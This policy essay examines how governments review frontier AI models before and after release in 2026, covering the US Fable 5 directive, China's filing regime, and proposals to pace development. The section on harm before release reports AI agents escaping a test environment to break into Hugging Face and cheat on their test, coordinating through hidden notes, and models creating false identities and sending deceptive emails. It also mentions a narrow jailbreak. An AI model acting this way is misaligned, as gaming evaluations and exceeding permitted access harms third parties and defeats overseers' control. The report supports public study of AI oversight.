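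Officials could do more with the same staff if they used AI well. A model could compare a developer's safety plan with its earlier versions, search thousands of pages of test records for contradictions, or run routine evaluations overnight. AI companies already use their models this way. If officials don't, the companies will produce documents faster than officials can read them.

Most governments are adopting AI slowly and without coordination. *AI and the public administration* (2026), a report by the French government inspectorate IGAS, found widespread testing but hardly any sharing between departments. Departments had each built their own tools even for common tasks such as summarising and translating. The inspectors thought specialised tools, such as those for detecting fraud, were the most promising, provided that departments develop them with the staff who will use them.

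The European Commission has similar problems. In October 2026, outside advisers led by its former secretary-general Catherine Day urged it to appoint AI officers by mid-2027 and run pilot projects in two or three volunteer departments by the end of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *EU Advisers Urge Commission to Build AI Roles and Sandboxes* (2026). If the length of tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every 131 days, it will have grown almost tenfold by then. The advisers said the gains from AI depend on changing how the administration works, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that organisations adapt more slowly than the technology improves.

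Governments have some reason to be cautious about using AI in their own work. An official who pastes a developer's confidential test results into a rival's chatbot may leak them, and a regulator that uses a company's model to check that company's paperwork loses some independence. An agency can avoid both problems by running an open-weight model on its own computers, though that model will be some months behind the best. The teams that test AI probably use it far more than the average ministry does, so slow adoption elsewhere in government limits them less directly. Slow adoption matters most in the departments that would have to act on their warnings, such as those that run benefit systems and hospitals.

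## Government action before a model is released

A government can act quickly even with few experts. The American testing centre has a tiny budget and no power over companies, but on June 12, 2026 the US government required Anthropic to take its two most advanced models offline, and the company did so the same day. One of them had been on general release for three days. Acting before a release is harder, because officials have to learn that a model exists, find out what it can do and have a way to stop the release before anyone outside the company has used the model.

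### Five degrees of control

Control before release comes in five degrees, from weakest to strongest:

- Being told: the developer informs an authority about the model, its test results or anything that has gone wrong.
- Testing: officials examine the model themselves.
- Advising: officials recommend changes, which the developer may ignore.
- Delaying: the developer waits for a set period or until officials finish a review.
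- Forbidding: the developer may not release the model if an authority objects.

| Government body or law | Strongest step before release | What backs it up |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Being told | Fines |
| UK AI Security Institute | Testing and advising | The company's consent |
| CAISSI (US) | Testing and advising | Voluntary agreements |
| White House framework of August 2026 (US) | Delaying, for up to 30 days | Formally nothing; in practice, the memory of June 12 |
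| EU AI Act | Forbidding, but developers need no prior approval | Orders and fines |
| China's 2023 measures | Forbidding until officials accept the company's filing | Orders to suspend the service |
| Italy's data protection authority | None; it acted against ChatGPT after release | EU privacy law |

In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold for systemic risk. This can happen well before release, since developers plan their training runs in advance. The developer can then go ahead unless the Commission intervenes. In China, a chatbot cannot launch until officials approve it. A shortage of staff therefore delays releases in China, whereas in the EU it allows more models to be released without intervention.

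The table shows formal powers, but an informal request can work as well as a ban if the company expects to suffer for refusing, as events in the United States showed.

### The road to the June order

President Trump began his second term by cancelling President Biden's executive order on AI, which had asked developers to evaluate their models and report on those with possible military uses. The administration changed course after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and kept it from the public because of its hacking abilities. By early May, White House officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on plans to vet new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The Commerce Department had also agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models. Two months earlier, the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic by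 declaring it a "supply chain risk", and this dispute later made the government's motives hard to judge.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409), which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their cyber abilities. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government helps choose. Section 3(c) rules out using these provisions to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

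A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days for review, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 131 days, it grows by 17% in 30 days and about 60% in 90. With a 90-day review, officials could still have been examining one of Anthropic's models when the next was ready.

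### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger tool, export controls. These restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad, and American rules also treat sharing such technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Anthropic reported in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that on June 12 it received a directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known use of American export controls of its kind.

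Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic said this jailbreak was narrow, meaning that it worked only for particular requests, whereas a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. It said the method was to ask Fable 5 to read a body of code and fix the flaws, and that this turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the jailbreak, but the government's letter didn't include enough detail to check its account.

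The government also had an earlier chance to object. In the weeks before the launch, American officials, the British institute, outside firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* attributes the directive to a jailbreak report, apparently from Amazon, and calls the decision arbitrary because it was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold.

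After two weeks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and both models returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

### OpenAI waits, and the framework stays secret

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. The day before, news broke that two White House offices had asked it to start with a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. About 20 companies got access. OpenAI said publicly that it was limiting the launch at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The administration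 cleared a broad launch on July 8. Officials had asked for the delay while they were still building their testing framework, so no published standard or test result explains why it lasted twelve days.

Officials finished the framework on time and went through it with selected companies on August 4. According to people cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4, it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, but does not define "state-of-the-art" or the risk. A group of officials from different offices reviews each model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of September 9 reported that companies could not photograph or scan the document and have largely had to rely on memory. One person said the definition of a covered model assumes companies know what the government means.

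The framework leaves out open-weight models. Officials may have wanted to avoid burdening American firms that compete with Chinese ones, and Alibaba and DeepSeek were unlikely to take part in a voluntary American review anyway. But nobody can withdraw weights once they are published, so review before release is most valuable for these models. Some open-weight developers also disliked the exclusion, because customers might come to prefer "government-approved" closed models (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

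Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and then sued. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's case. On October 30 the government answered that all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, were exempt from disclosure, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). It withheld the seven-page framework under exemptions for classified material, information that other laws keep secret, and privileged internal documents. The exemption for privileged internal documents is an odd fit because officials had already shown the framework to the companies it concerns.

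### The September accord

On September 29 Trump and the heads or founders of several leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta. The companies promised to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to assess whether the controls work, and have a board committee read the auditor's reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that its text leaves open the possibility of making these steps law later.

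Trump also told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Competitors have a reason to report each other's failures, and Amazon's apparent role in June suggests that officials listen. But a rival's report can be self-serving, and Amazon competes with the other developers as well as investing in Anthropic. In November, ABC News reported that the administration had not explained how it would monitor whether companies keep their promises. The accord ranks below "being told" on the five-step scale because the auditors report to the companies' boards.

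### Whether this is a licensing system

The United States does not license AI models, in the sense of making it illegal to release one without official permission. A company that skipped the review would break no law that anyone has identified. Just Security pointed out that a mandatory permit system would need authority from Congress that the order doesn't invoke.

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, thinks that what companies can do in practice matters more. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the center, he concedes that no single step created such a system. But he argues that the steps together let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may use it. Other companies could see from the June 12 directive what might happen if they refused,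 so OpenAI's "voluntary" delay was not really voluntary. Conner (2026) made the case again in October in *The Many Open Questions*, written for Lawfare. Nobody outside the process knew which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain because its institute can test only what companies agree to share.

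Critics on the right reached the same conclusion earlier. On the day OpenAI began its restricted launch, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the order as an involuntary preapproval regime. Adam Thierer, who usually defends the law's slowness, told Nolan that the administration seemed about to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy.

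The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, defends the order as a standard version of what companies already did. OpenAI, for example, had a programme that gave trusted security experts access to its models before their public release. The institute's description is fair to the order as written, but it doesn't cover a directive that removed a product from the market.

Conner is probably right about June and July 2026, when two of the three leading developers changed what they offered because officials wanted them to. There is less evidence of a lasting system, because no company has tested what happens if it publicly refuses a request. If this is licensing, it lacks most of the protections that applicants have in other licensing systems. A drug company, for example, can read the standard its medicine must meet, expects a decision by a certain date, and can challenge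 a refusal in court.

### China's filing system

China set up a formal approval system much faster than most democracies pass a law. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft measures on generative AI on April 11, 2023, and the final version took effect four months later, on August 15. The regulator and six other agencies issued it under existing laws on data and cybersecurity, so no parliament had to vote. They still made changes after public comment. For example, the draft required generated content to be true and accurate, while the final version called for companies to take effective measures to make content truer and more accurate.

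In China, a company must assess the security of any service capable of shaping public opinion and file details with the regulator before offering it to the public. In practice, this covers most chatbots. The Chinese term means "filing" rather than "approval", but officials test the service, and it can't open to the public until they accept the filing. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but couldn't open it to everyone until August 31. By the end of 2024, regulators had accepted about 300 services. Apps that just build on an accepted model can now use a simpler registration.

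Technical guidance from 2024, which became a national standard in 2025, indicates what the test involves. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and its service must refuse at least 95% of those it is supposed to refuse. Many of the forbidden topics are political. Much less of the guidance concerns whether a model could plan a cyberattack or escape its developer's control. China has therefore shown that a state can review hundreds of AI services before launch, but its review mainly covers what officials can judge by reading answers.

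The James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank, argues that the Chinese government turned registration into licensing and can now veto what AI products tell people. It warns that the White House could gain similar leverage. An official who can delay a finished model's release, and the revenue from it, can ask for concessions unrelated to safety. Conner worries that an administration could name one political party's committee a "trusted partner" before an election and leave out the other. Nobody has shown that officials have done either, but outsiders could not easily tell while the list of partners stays secret.

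### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy acted as quickly as the United States and much more openly. On March 30, 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. The authority's stated reasons included a recent data leak, the lack of a clear legal basis for training on personal data, and the absence of any check on children's ages. OpenAI blocked Italian users the next day. In April the authority published conditions with deadlines, including that OpenAI tell people how it used their data and let them object. OpenAI met enough of the conditions for the service to return on April 28.

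ChatGPT in Italy and Fable 5 were both offline for less than a month, and both governments acted under laws not written for chatbots. The Italian authority, however, published its order and publicly told the company how to comply. It also had a much easier question to answer, because it could see from OpenAI's website that nothing stopped a ten-year-old from signing up. Judging whether a jailbreak makes a model dangerous takes experts and tests.

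Italy's data protection authority acted against both ChatGPT and DeepSeek only after their release. Italians had already typed personal details into ChatGPT, and no order could undo that disclosure. In January 2025 the authority blocked DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, within weeks of its app's appearance, but people could still download the model's weights and run them on their own computers.

### What official testers see

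The American and British institutes have tested models before release since 2024, but no law sets a minimum testing period. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given testers only days for some models, compared with up to six months for GPT-4. Anthropic mentioned weeks of testing in its statement on Fable 5. The White House framework could lengthen the typical test to a month, which is enough to run standard tests several times but leaves less time to investigate unexpected results.

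Government testers get different kinds of access as well as different amounts of time. Companies have at times given the British institute versions without safeguards, unreleased designs for safeguards, and the internal reasoning of the systems that monitor users. The White House has instead asked companies for models as close to launch as possible. Testing these gives more accurate results, since an early version may behave differently. But by then the company has announced dates, reserved computing power and signed customers, so changing the model to fix a serious fault has become expensive. Collingridge's dilemma therefore arises within the weeks before a release.

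No public record shows that a finding by either institute has stopped a release. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that publicly known jailbreaks got past its built-in safeguards in most cases. Anthropic released the model in October, and the institutes published their results in November. Tests more often lead to changes in a product than stop its release. In 2025, for example, the American centre found flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI reported fixing them within one business day.

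This record could mean that the models tested so far were not dangerous enough to hold back, or that the institutes found reasons for delay that companies declined to act on. The public can't tell which is right, because companies can refuse and the American centre has stopped publishing. The two interventions of June 2026 don't settle the question, because one apparently followed a tip from a competitor and the other came before the testing framework existed.

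### Harm before release

Several incidents in the summer of 2026 happened while companies were testing models, so a review tied to release could not have prevented them. In the most serious, AI agents at OpenAI got out of their test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face to cheat on the test they were taking, according to Stan. At a security conference in August, OpenAI researchers traced the attack to early May, Nolan reported, when agents that struggled with security exercises had begun leaving notes for one another in an internal software store. The notes grew into a kind of message board, where the agents divided up work.

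Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company's systems and made unauthorised changes. A contractor, Irregular, had accidentally left the model connected to the internet during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic had disclosed the same kind of mistake a week earlier. Irregular stressed that Meta's model had not escaped from anything, which makes the incident less alarming as evidence about the model but does not reduce the harm to the other company.

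Testing a dangerous model is itself risky, and the risk grows as more organisations do it. During the British institute's cyber tests in July, Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The actions included creating false identities and sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some of their safeguards. It later began building tighter network controls.

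These cases expose a weakness in any rule that begins to apply at release. At least one of the models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased. Another was GPT-5.6 Sol, whose launch the administration had cleared on July 8. Even a perfect review of the public version might have taught the government little about how the model would behave with fewer safeguards, among many copies of itself, on tasks lasting days.

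A company can lose control of an unreleased model in other ways. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* points out that foreign spies would rather steal the newest internal model than wait months for the public one. It also warns that a company may come to rely on an internal model that is unreliable or sabotages its work.

### Which laws reach internal deployment

Few laws cover what a company does with its own model. The EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Its preamble suggests that internal use can count as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights, but nobody has yet tested how widely this applies. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks they see in their internal use of models. China's measures don't cover anything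 a company does not offer to the public, and Britain has no law on the subject.

The White House framework may restrict companies more than its voluntary status suggests. During the 30-day review, developers are supposed to keep the model in a secure environment, log who uses it and limit their employees' access. If companies follow these terms strictly, they can't use a new model for their own research while officials examine it. But the company chooses when the 30 days begin, and it may have used the model internally for months by then.

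General law still applies after something goes wrong. The June order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That works against a criminal who uses a chatbot but is less useful against a developer whose agents attacked someone without being instructed to, because the main American hacking statute punishes intentional access.

The government also lacks information about AI incidents. Congress has not defined what counts as one or who must investigate it, and the White House framework contains no procedure for publicly reporting incidents that happen before release. After the summer's attacks, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI called for mandatory reports, a power to investigate serious incidents and more insight into how companies use models internally. Mandatory reporting would be a modest step because officials would not have to judge whether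 a model is safe. But it only works if companies notice what their agents do, and OpenAI allegedly failed to notice what its agents did.

### What fast executive action proves

The US government finished a framework about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and it took Fable 5 off the market in an afternoon. These cases show that governments are not always too slow to regulate AI. The government could act this quickly because a president can act without a vote, and because the models ran on the servers of a company that complied.

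The legal basis was weak. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that export rules fit poorly because a chatbot's future answers do not exist yet, and the Commerce Department's own export bureau has taken the position that merely potential access to technology is not an export. The government might have listed the models themselves as controlled goods, but in 2025 the Trump administration had rescinded the Biden administration's rule that would have created a category for model weights. These weaknesses did not protect Anthropic, which complied at once, and a court would hardly have settled the question in the 18 days before the controls ended.

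A defender of the directive could reply that a short suspension, even if mistaken, does little harm and is easy to reverse, which is the kind of action Collingridge recommended. Had the jailbreak been as serious as officials feared, waiting for Congress would have been far worse. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. This defence is reasonable for a single emergency but weaker for routine regulation, because a company can't meet a standard in advance if it can't find out what the standard is, and customers abroad now know that they may lose a product overnight because of their nationality.

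Governments can also act quickly without acting competently. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, a former technology adviser to the Biden administration, said officials had done no preparation and hired none of the experts they needed because they had dismissed the risks. Khan called the result "almost vibes-based". As a former official of the other party, Khan is not neutral, but the public facts fit the criticism fairly well. The government helped to test Fable 5 for weeks, let it launch, and reversed itself three days later over a flaw that its developer considered trivial. In Michael Mann's terms, the government had despotic power without much infrastructural power, because officials could stop a model at will but could not show that they had picked the right one.

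Although Anthropic lost its best products for 18 days, it still wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. Conner also wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. Governments could act almost as quickly under such a law, since Italy's authority published its reasons on the first day and still had ChatGPT offline by the second. But the law would not provide people who can tell a trivial jailbreak from a dangerous one, and without them the government could still make the wrong decision, even if it acted lawfully and openly.

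## Revisable rules and slower AI development

Governments can try to act faster, or companies can develop AI more slowly. Most proposals for faster government shorten one or two of the four parts of regulatory lag (recognition, decision, implementation and enforcement). Slower development instead gives all four more time to finish.

### Letting an agency change the numbers

The EU AI Act sets its computing threshold for systemic risk at 10²⁵ operations. Legislators expected this number to become outdated, so they let the Commission change it by a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. Passing the AI Act took 38 months. Delegation therefore shortens the decision stage, provided the agency has staff who can work out what the new threshold should be.

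Updating a computing-power threshold is difficult because the agency can have reason to raise it and to lower it at the same time. Ordinary models will eventually cross a fixed threshold, as Dickinson and Frazier warned, so the agency would need to raise it to exempt them. But developers also learn to get the same abilities from less computing power, and a higher threshold would miss more of the dangerous models built this way. If the amount needed falls by two thirds a year, abilities that took 10²⁵ operations in 2024 take about 10²⁴ in 2026. The AI Act partly addresses this by also letting the Commission designate individual models below the threshold, for example after a warning from its scientific panel.

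American controls on chip exports are an example of rules that an agency can revise without a vote in Congress. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on computing speed and on how fast chips exchange data. Within about a month Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip that exchanged data just slowly enough to be legal. Even without needing a vote, the department took a year to close this loophole, in October 2023.

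### Expiry dates, starting conditions and sandboxes

Dickinson and Frazier would prefer few AI statutes, but they recommend three features for any that legislators pass. A sunset clause makes a law expire unless legislators renew it. A sunrise clause delays a law's start until a condition is met, such as a regulator having enough experts. A mandatory review requires someone to check later whether the law worked, using measures set out in the law.

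Sunset clauses can shorten the lag only indirectly, by making it less risky to legislate early. As Collingridge argued, a mistake does less harm when it is easy to reverse. The record is mixed. When Congress passed the Patriot Act after the attacks of September 11, 2001, it set an expiry date for 16 of the new surveillance powers, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. Useful laws can also expire by accident. A 2015 law that protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks had wide support in both parties, but it lapsed for six weeks in late 2025 because Congress was deadlocked over the federal budget.

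The Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus contained a sunrise clause, which tied when duties would start to technical standards, but Parliament and the Council replaced it with fixed dates. Such a clause protects companies from duties that nobody can yet explain. It also lets a government that dislikes a law easily stop it by never paying for the experts needed to write the standards, and the companies whose employees sit on the standards committees would gain from slow work.

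Dickinson and Frazier doubt that American legislators will make much use of these tools. Adaptive laws require legislators to fund evaluators, commission studies and explain changes that look like backtracking, while voters reward visible action.

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries out a product on a limited scale under an authority's supervision, with some rules relaxed. This can speed up the recognition of problems, because officials see them early, and the implementation of rules, because companies learn how to comply. Supervising each company takes a lot of staff time. Britain's financial regulator opened a sandbox in 2016 and accepted 24 of the 69 firms that applied to the first round. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements later found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering it. This is good evidence that sandboxes help start-ups, but weak evidence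 about whether customers were safer.

The AI Act required every member state to set up at least one AI sandbox. Companies that follow the authority's guidance in a sandbox in good faith are not fined, but they still have to pay for any damage they do. Sandboxes suit a hospital testing software that reads X-rays better than they suit frontier models, because they protect the public only if the harm stays inside, and several models broke into outside systems during tests in 2026.

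### A rule triggered by a measurement

Legislators can also write a rule in advance that takes effect only when a measurement reaches a set level. Liu recommends such rules for robots that run on AI, along with funds that pay out automatically when automation hurts workers.

Amodei proposed a triggered rule for frontier models in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When a company trains a model that is significantly more capable than earlier ones, it would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using that model to make future models more capable. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without any human involvement or understanding. With a 60-day wait, the rule might work like this:

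1. A law creates the duty to wait. An agency publishes the tests and says how large an improvement counts.
2. A developer finishes training a model on March 1. The wait starts at once, because a ban that began only after testing would come too late.
3. On March 15 licensed testers report their results. If the improvement is too small to count, the wait ends that day.
4. If it is large enough, the wait continues. The developer may test the model and use it for safety research, while outside evaluators check the company's logs for forbidden uses.
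5. On April 30 the wait ends, unless the agency has found a problem and extended it.

Nobody has to propose or negotiate anything in March, so decision and implementation take no time. The only remaining delay is in recognizing that a model has passed the trigger. METR's range for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was so wide that nobody could have said whether the model had passed a trigger set at 16 hours. A developer could also release a series of small improvements, each below the trigger.

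The United States has used a triggered rule since 1970 to extend unemployment benefits in states where unemployment is high. This works because the government publishes unemployment figures every month by a method most people accept. But the trigger required unemployment to be higher than in the previous two years, so in 2010 some states were about to lose the extra benefits because unemployment had stayed high instead of rising. Congress had to let them compare with an earlier year. A rule that compares each AI model with the one before it has a similar weakness, since a dangerous model may be only slightly better than a predecessor that was already dangerous.

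OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a different measurement, perplexity. It measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) considers this a good option but not the best one. Pachocki noted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses advances made after the initial training. Larsen and colleagues add that developers could game it. For example, a company could probably build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would make it bad at predicting ordinary text and so keep its perplexity above the limit.

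### Licensed private regulators

Governments that can't hire enough experts could license private firms to regulate AI companies. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed this in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would set the results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. AI companies would have to buy regulation from a licensed regulator of their choice. These regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of getting the required results, and the government would take away the licence of any that failed. This could speed up implementation and enforcement, because private regulators can pay high salaries and change their methods without a vote. The government would still need enough experts to notice when a private regulator is failing.

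California considered a voluntary version in 2025. Senator Jerry McNerney's bill, SB 813, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI systems, and as introduced it gave certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. It did not become law that year. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei revived part of the idea in November 2026, calling for mandatory tests by government agencies or organisations they license. But Amodei would not let compliance protect a company from lawsuits, and Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Without that protection, few companies would volunteer for a strict regulator, so the scheme would have to be compulsory, as Hadfield and Clark intended.

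Critics expect private regulators to compete on leniency, since AI companies will choose the least demanding one. Credit rating agencies did roughly this before the financial crisis of 2008. Banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and Moody's later downgraded 83% of the securities it had given its top rating in 2006. A government could withdraw the licences of lax regulators, but only after their failures come to light, and with catastrophic risks a lax regulator may look as good as a strict one until a catastrophe happens.

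An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that the problem can be reduced. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and three other economists found that auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit for particles in smoke, when 59% actually were. For a random group of plants, the economists assigned the auditors by lot, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and remeasured some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that should have failed, and their plants cut pollution. So private inspection can work if the company neither picks nor pays the inspector. But that removes much of the competition that Hadfield and Clark hoped would improve regulation, and a model's dangers are far harder to remeasure than smoke.

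### Governments that use AI to regulate

AI can already draft laws. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed an ordinance on stolen water meters, and the councillor who proposed it revealed afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. AI also helps officials analyse responses from the public. In 2025 the British government tried a tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses about cosmetic procedures and reported that it found nearly the same themes as officials had. The government estimated that its staff spend 75,000 days a year analysing such responses.

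In one use of AI for monitoring, France's tax authority searched aerial photographs and found about 20,000 undeclared swimming pools, worth €10 million in tax. Each result was easy to check, because a pool is either there or not. Michigan used a less advanced system to accuse people of unemployment fraud. The state later reviewed about 22,000 accusations made without human involvement and found that 93% were wrong. A regulator that used AI to accuse developers of breaking safety rules would need staff to check the accusations, so AI would save it less time than it seems.

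Drafting is also a small part of the delay. The Commission proposed the AI Act 14 months after its white paper on AI, and the first enforcement powers over model makers came 78 months after the white paper. If AI had cut those 14 months to one, the wait would still have been 65 months. Most of the remaining time went to negotiation and to transition periods that legislators chose. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree. Faster drafting doesn't help when France, Germany and Italy oppose a rule, or when a governor vetoes it. AI might help negotiators find compromises, but it could equally help every lobby write more amendments.

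### Companies that slow down

In late July 2026, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to find ways to pace AI development, according to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI responded that AI development may one day accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it, Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

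OpenAI soon stopped some of its own training twice. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after its models attacked Hugging Face. In September it paused again after finding that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites, for example by reposting public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

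Training restarted on October 1 after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), although the pause lasted about six days if it began when Condon says it did. By then OpenAI had tightened security and cut frontier training off from the internet, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. These pauses were long enough to fix a specific fault, and OpenAI itself decided when the fault was fixed.

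In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued for a broader slowdown. Amodei wrote that pausing made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Researchers can learn this from current models, in Amodei's view, and "an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risk. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents that behaved as badly as those that attacked Hugging Face, but were more capable, could take over much of the internet.

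On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights, and no incident had prompted the decision. It moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to projects such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.

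### What the delays delay

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, used a computer model to estimate the effect of these steps. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The calculation assumes Anthropic's other research continues. Researchers can keep improving their methods on existing models, so the run that starts in January will begin with better methods than one started in November would have. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

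*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That can be true for security, because the delay gives Anthropic's security staff six more weeks before there are more powerful weights to steal. But the delay hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives, which is what matters for a legislature trying to pass a law first.

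A waiting period achieves more because it applies again to every new model. The mathematician Olle Häggström still finds 14 days absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the most dangerous level. Six 14-day waits total 84 days, which is an upper limit on the delay because research continues on the previous model during each wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

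A larger slowdown would require companies to do less research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they use their computing power, that independent auditors verify the figures, and that a cap then limit the share spent on capabilities research. In the paper's example, a company that spends 64% of its computing power on such research would cut this to 19% and use much of the rest to serve customers. A cap costs companies less than a shutdown because their chips still earn money.

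| Measure | Main assumption | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Training delay of six weeks | Other research continues | 2–3 days, for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait | In use throughout the period of rapid self-improvement | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research; 4 weeks for automation of nearly all office work |
| 60–90-day wait | Starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement | About 2 months; 3.5–5 months |
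| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | Starts in January 2027 | About a year, for the start of runaway self-improvement |

All of these figures come from people who want a much longer slowdown, and Lifland calls the results for the 60–90-day wait highly uncertain. The ranking of the measures is more reliable than the exact numbers, because it follows from how much research each measure stops.

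### How long a pause has to last

The record of recent AI rules gives a rough idea of how much time each part of the lag needs.

| Part of the lag | A quick example | A slow example |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 11 weeks: METR's examination of research at Anthropic | 6½ years: from the DeepNude app to the EU's investigation of X |
| Decision (proposal to signature) | 8 months: the EU's Digital Omnibus | 38 months: the EU AI Act |
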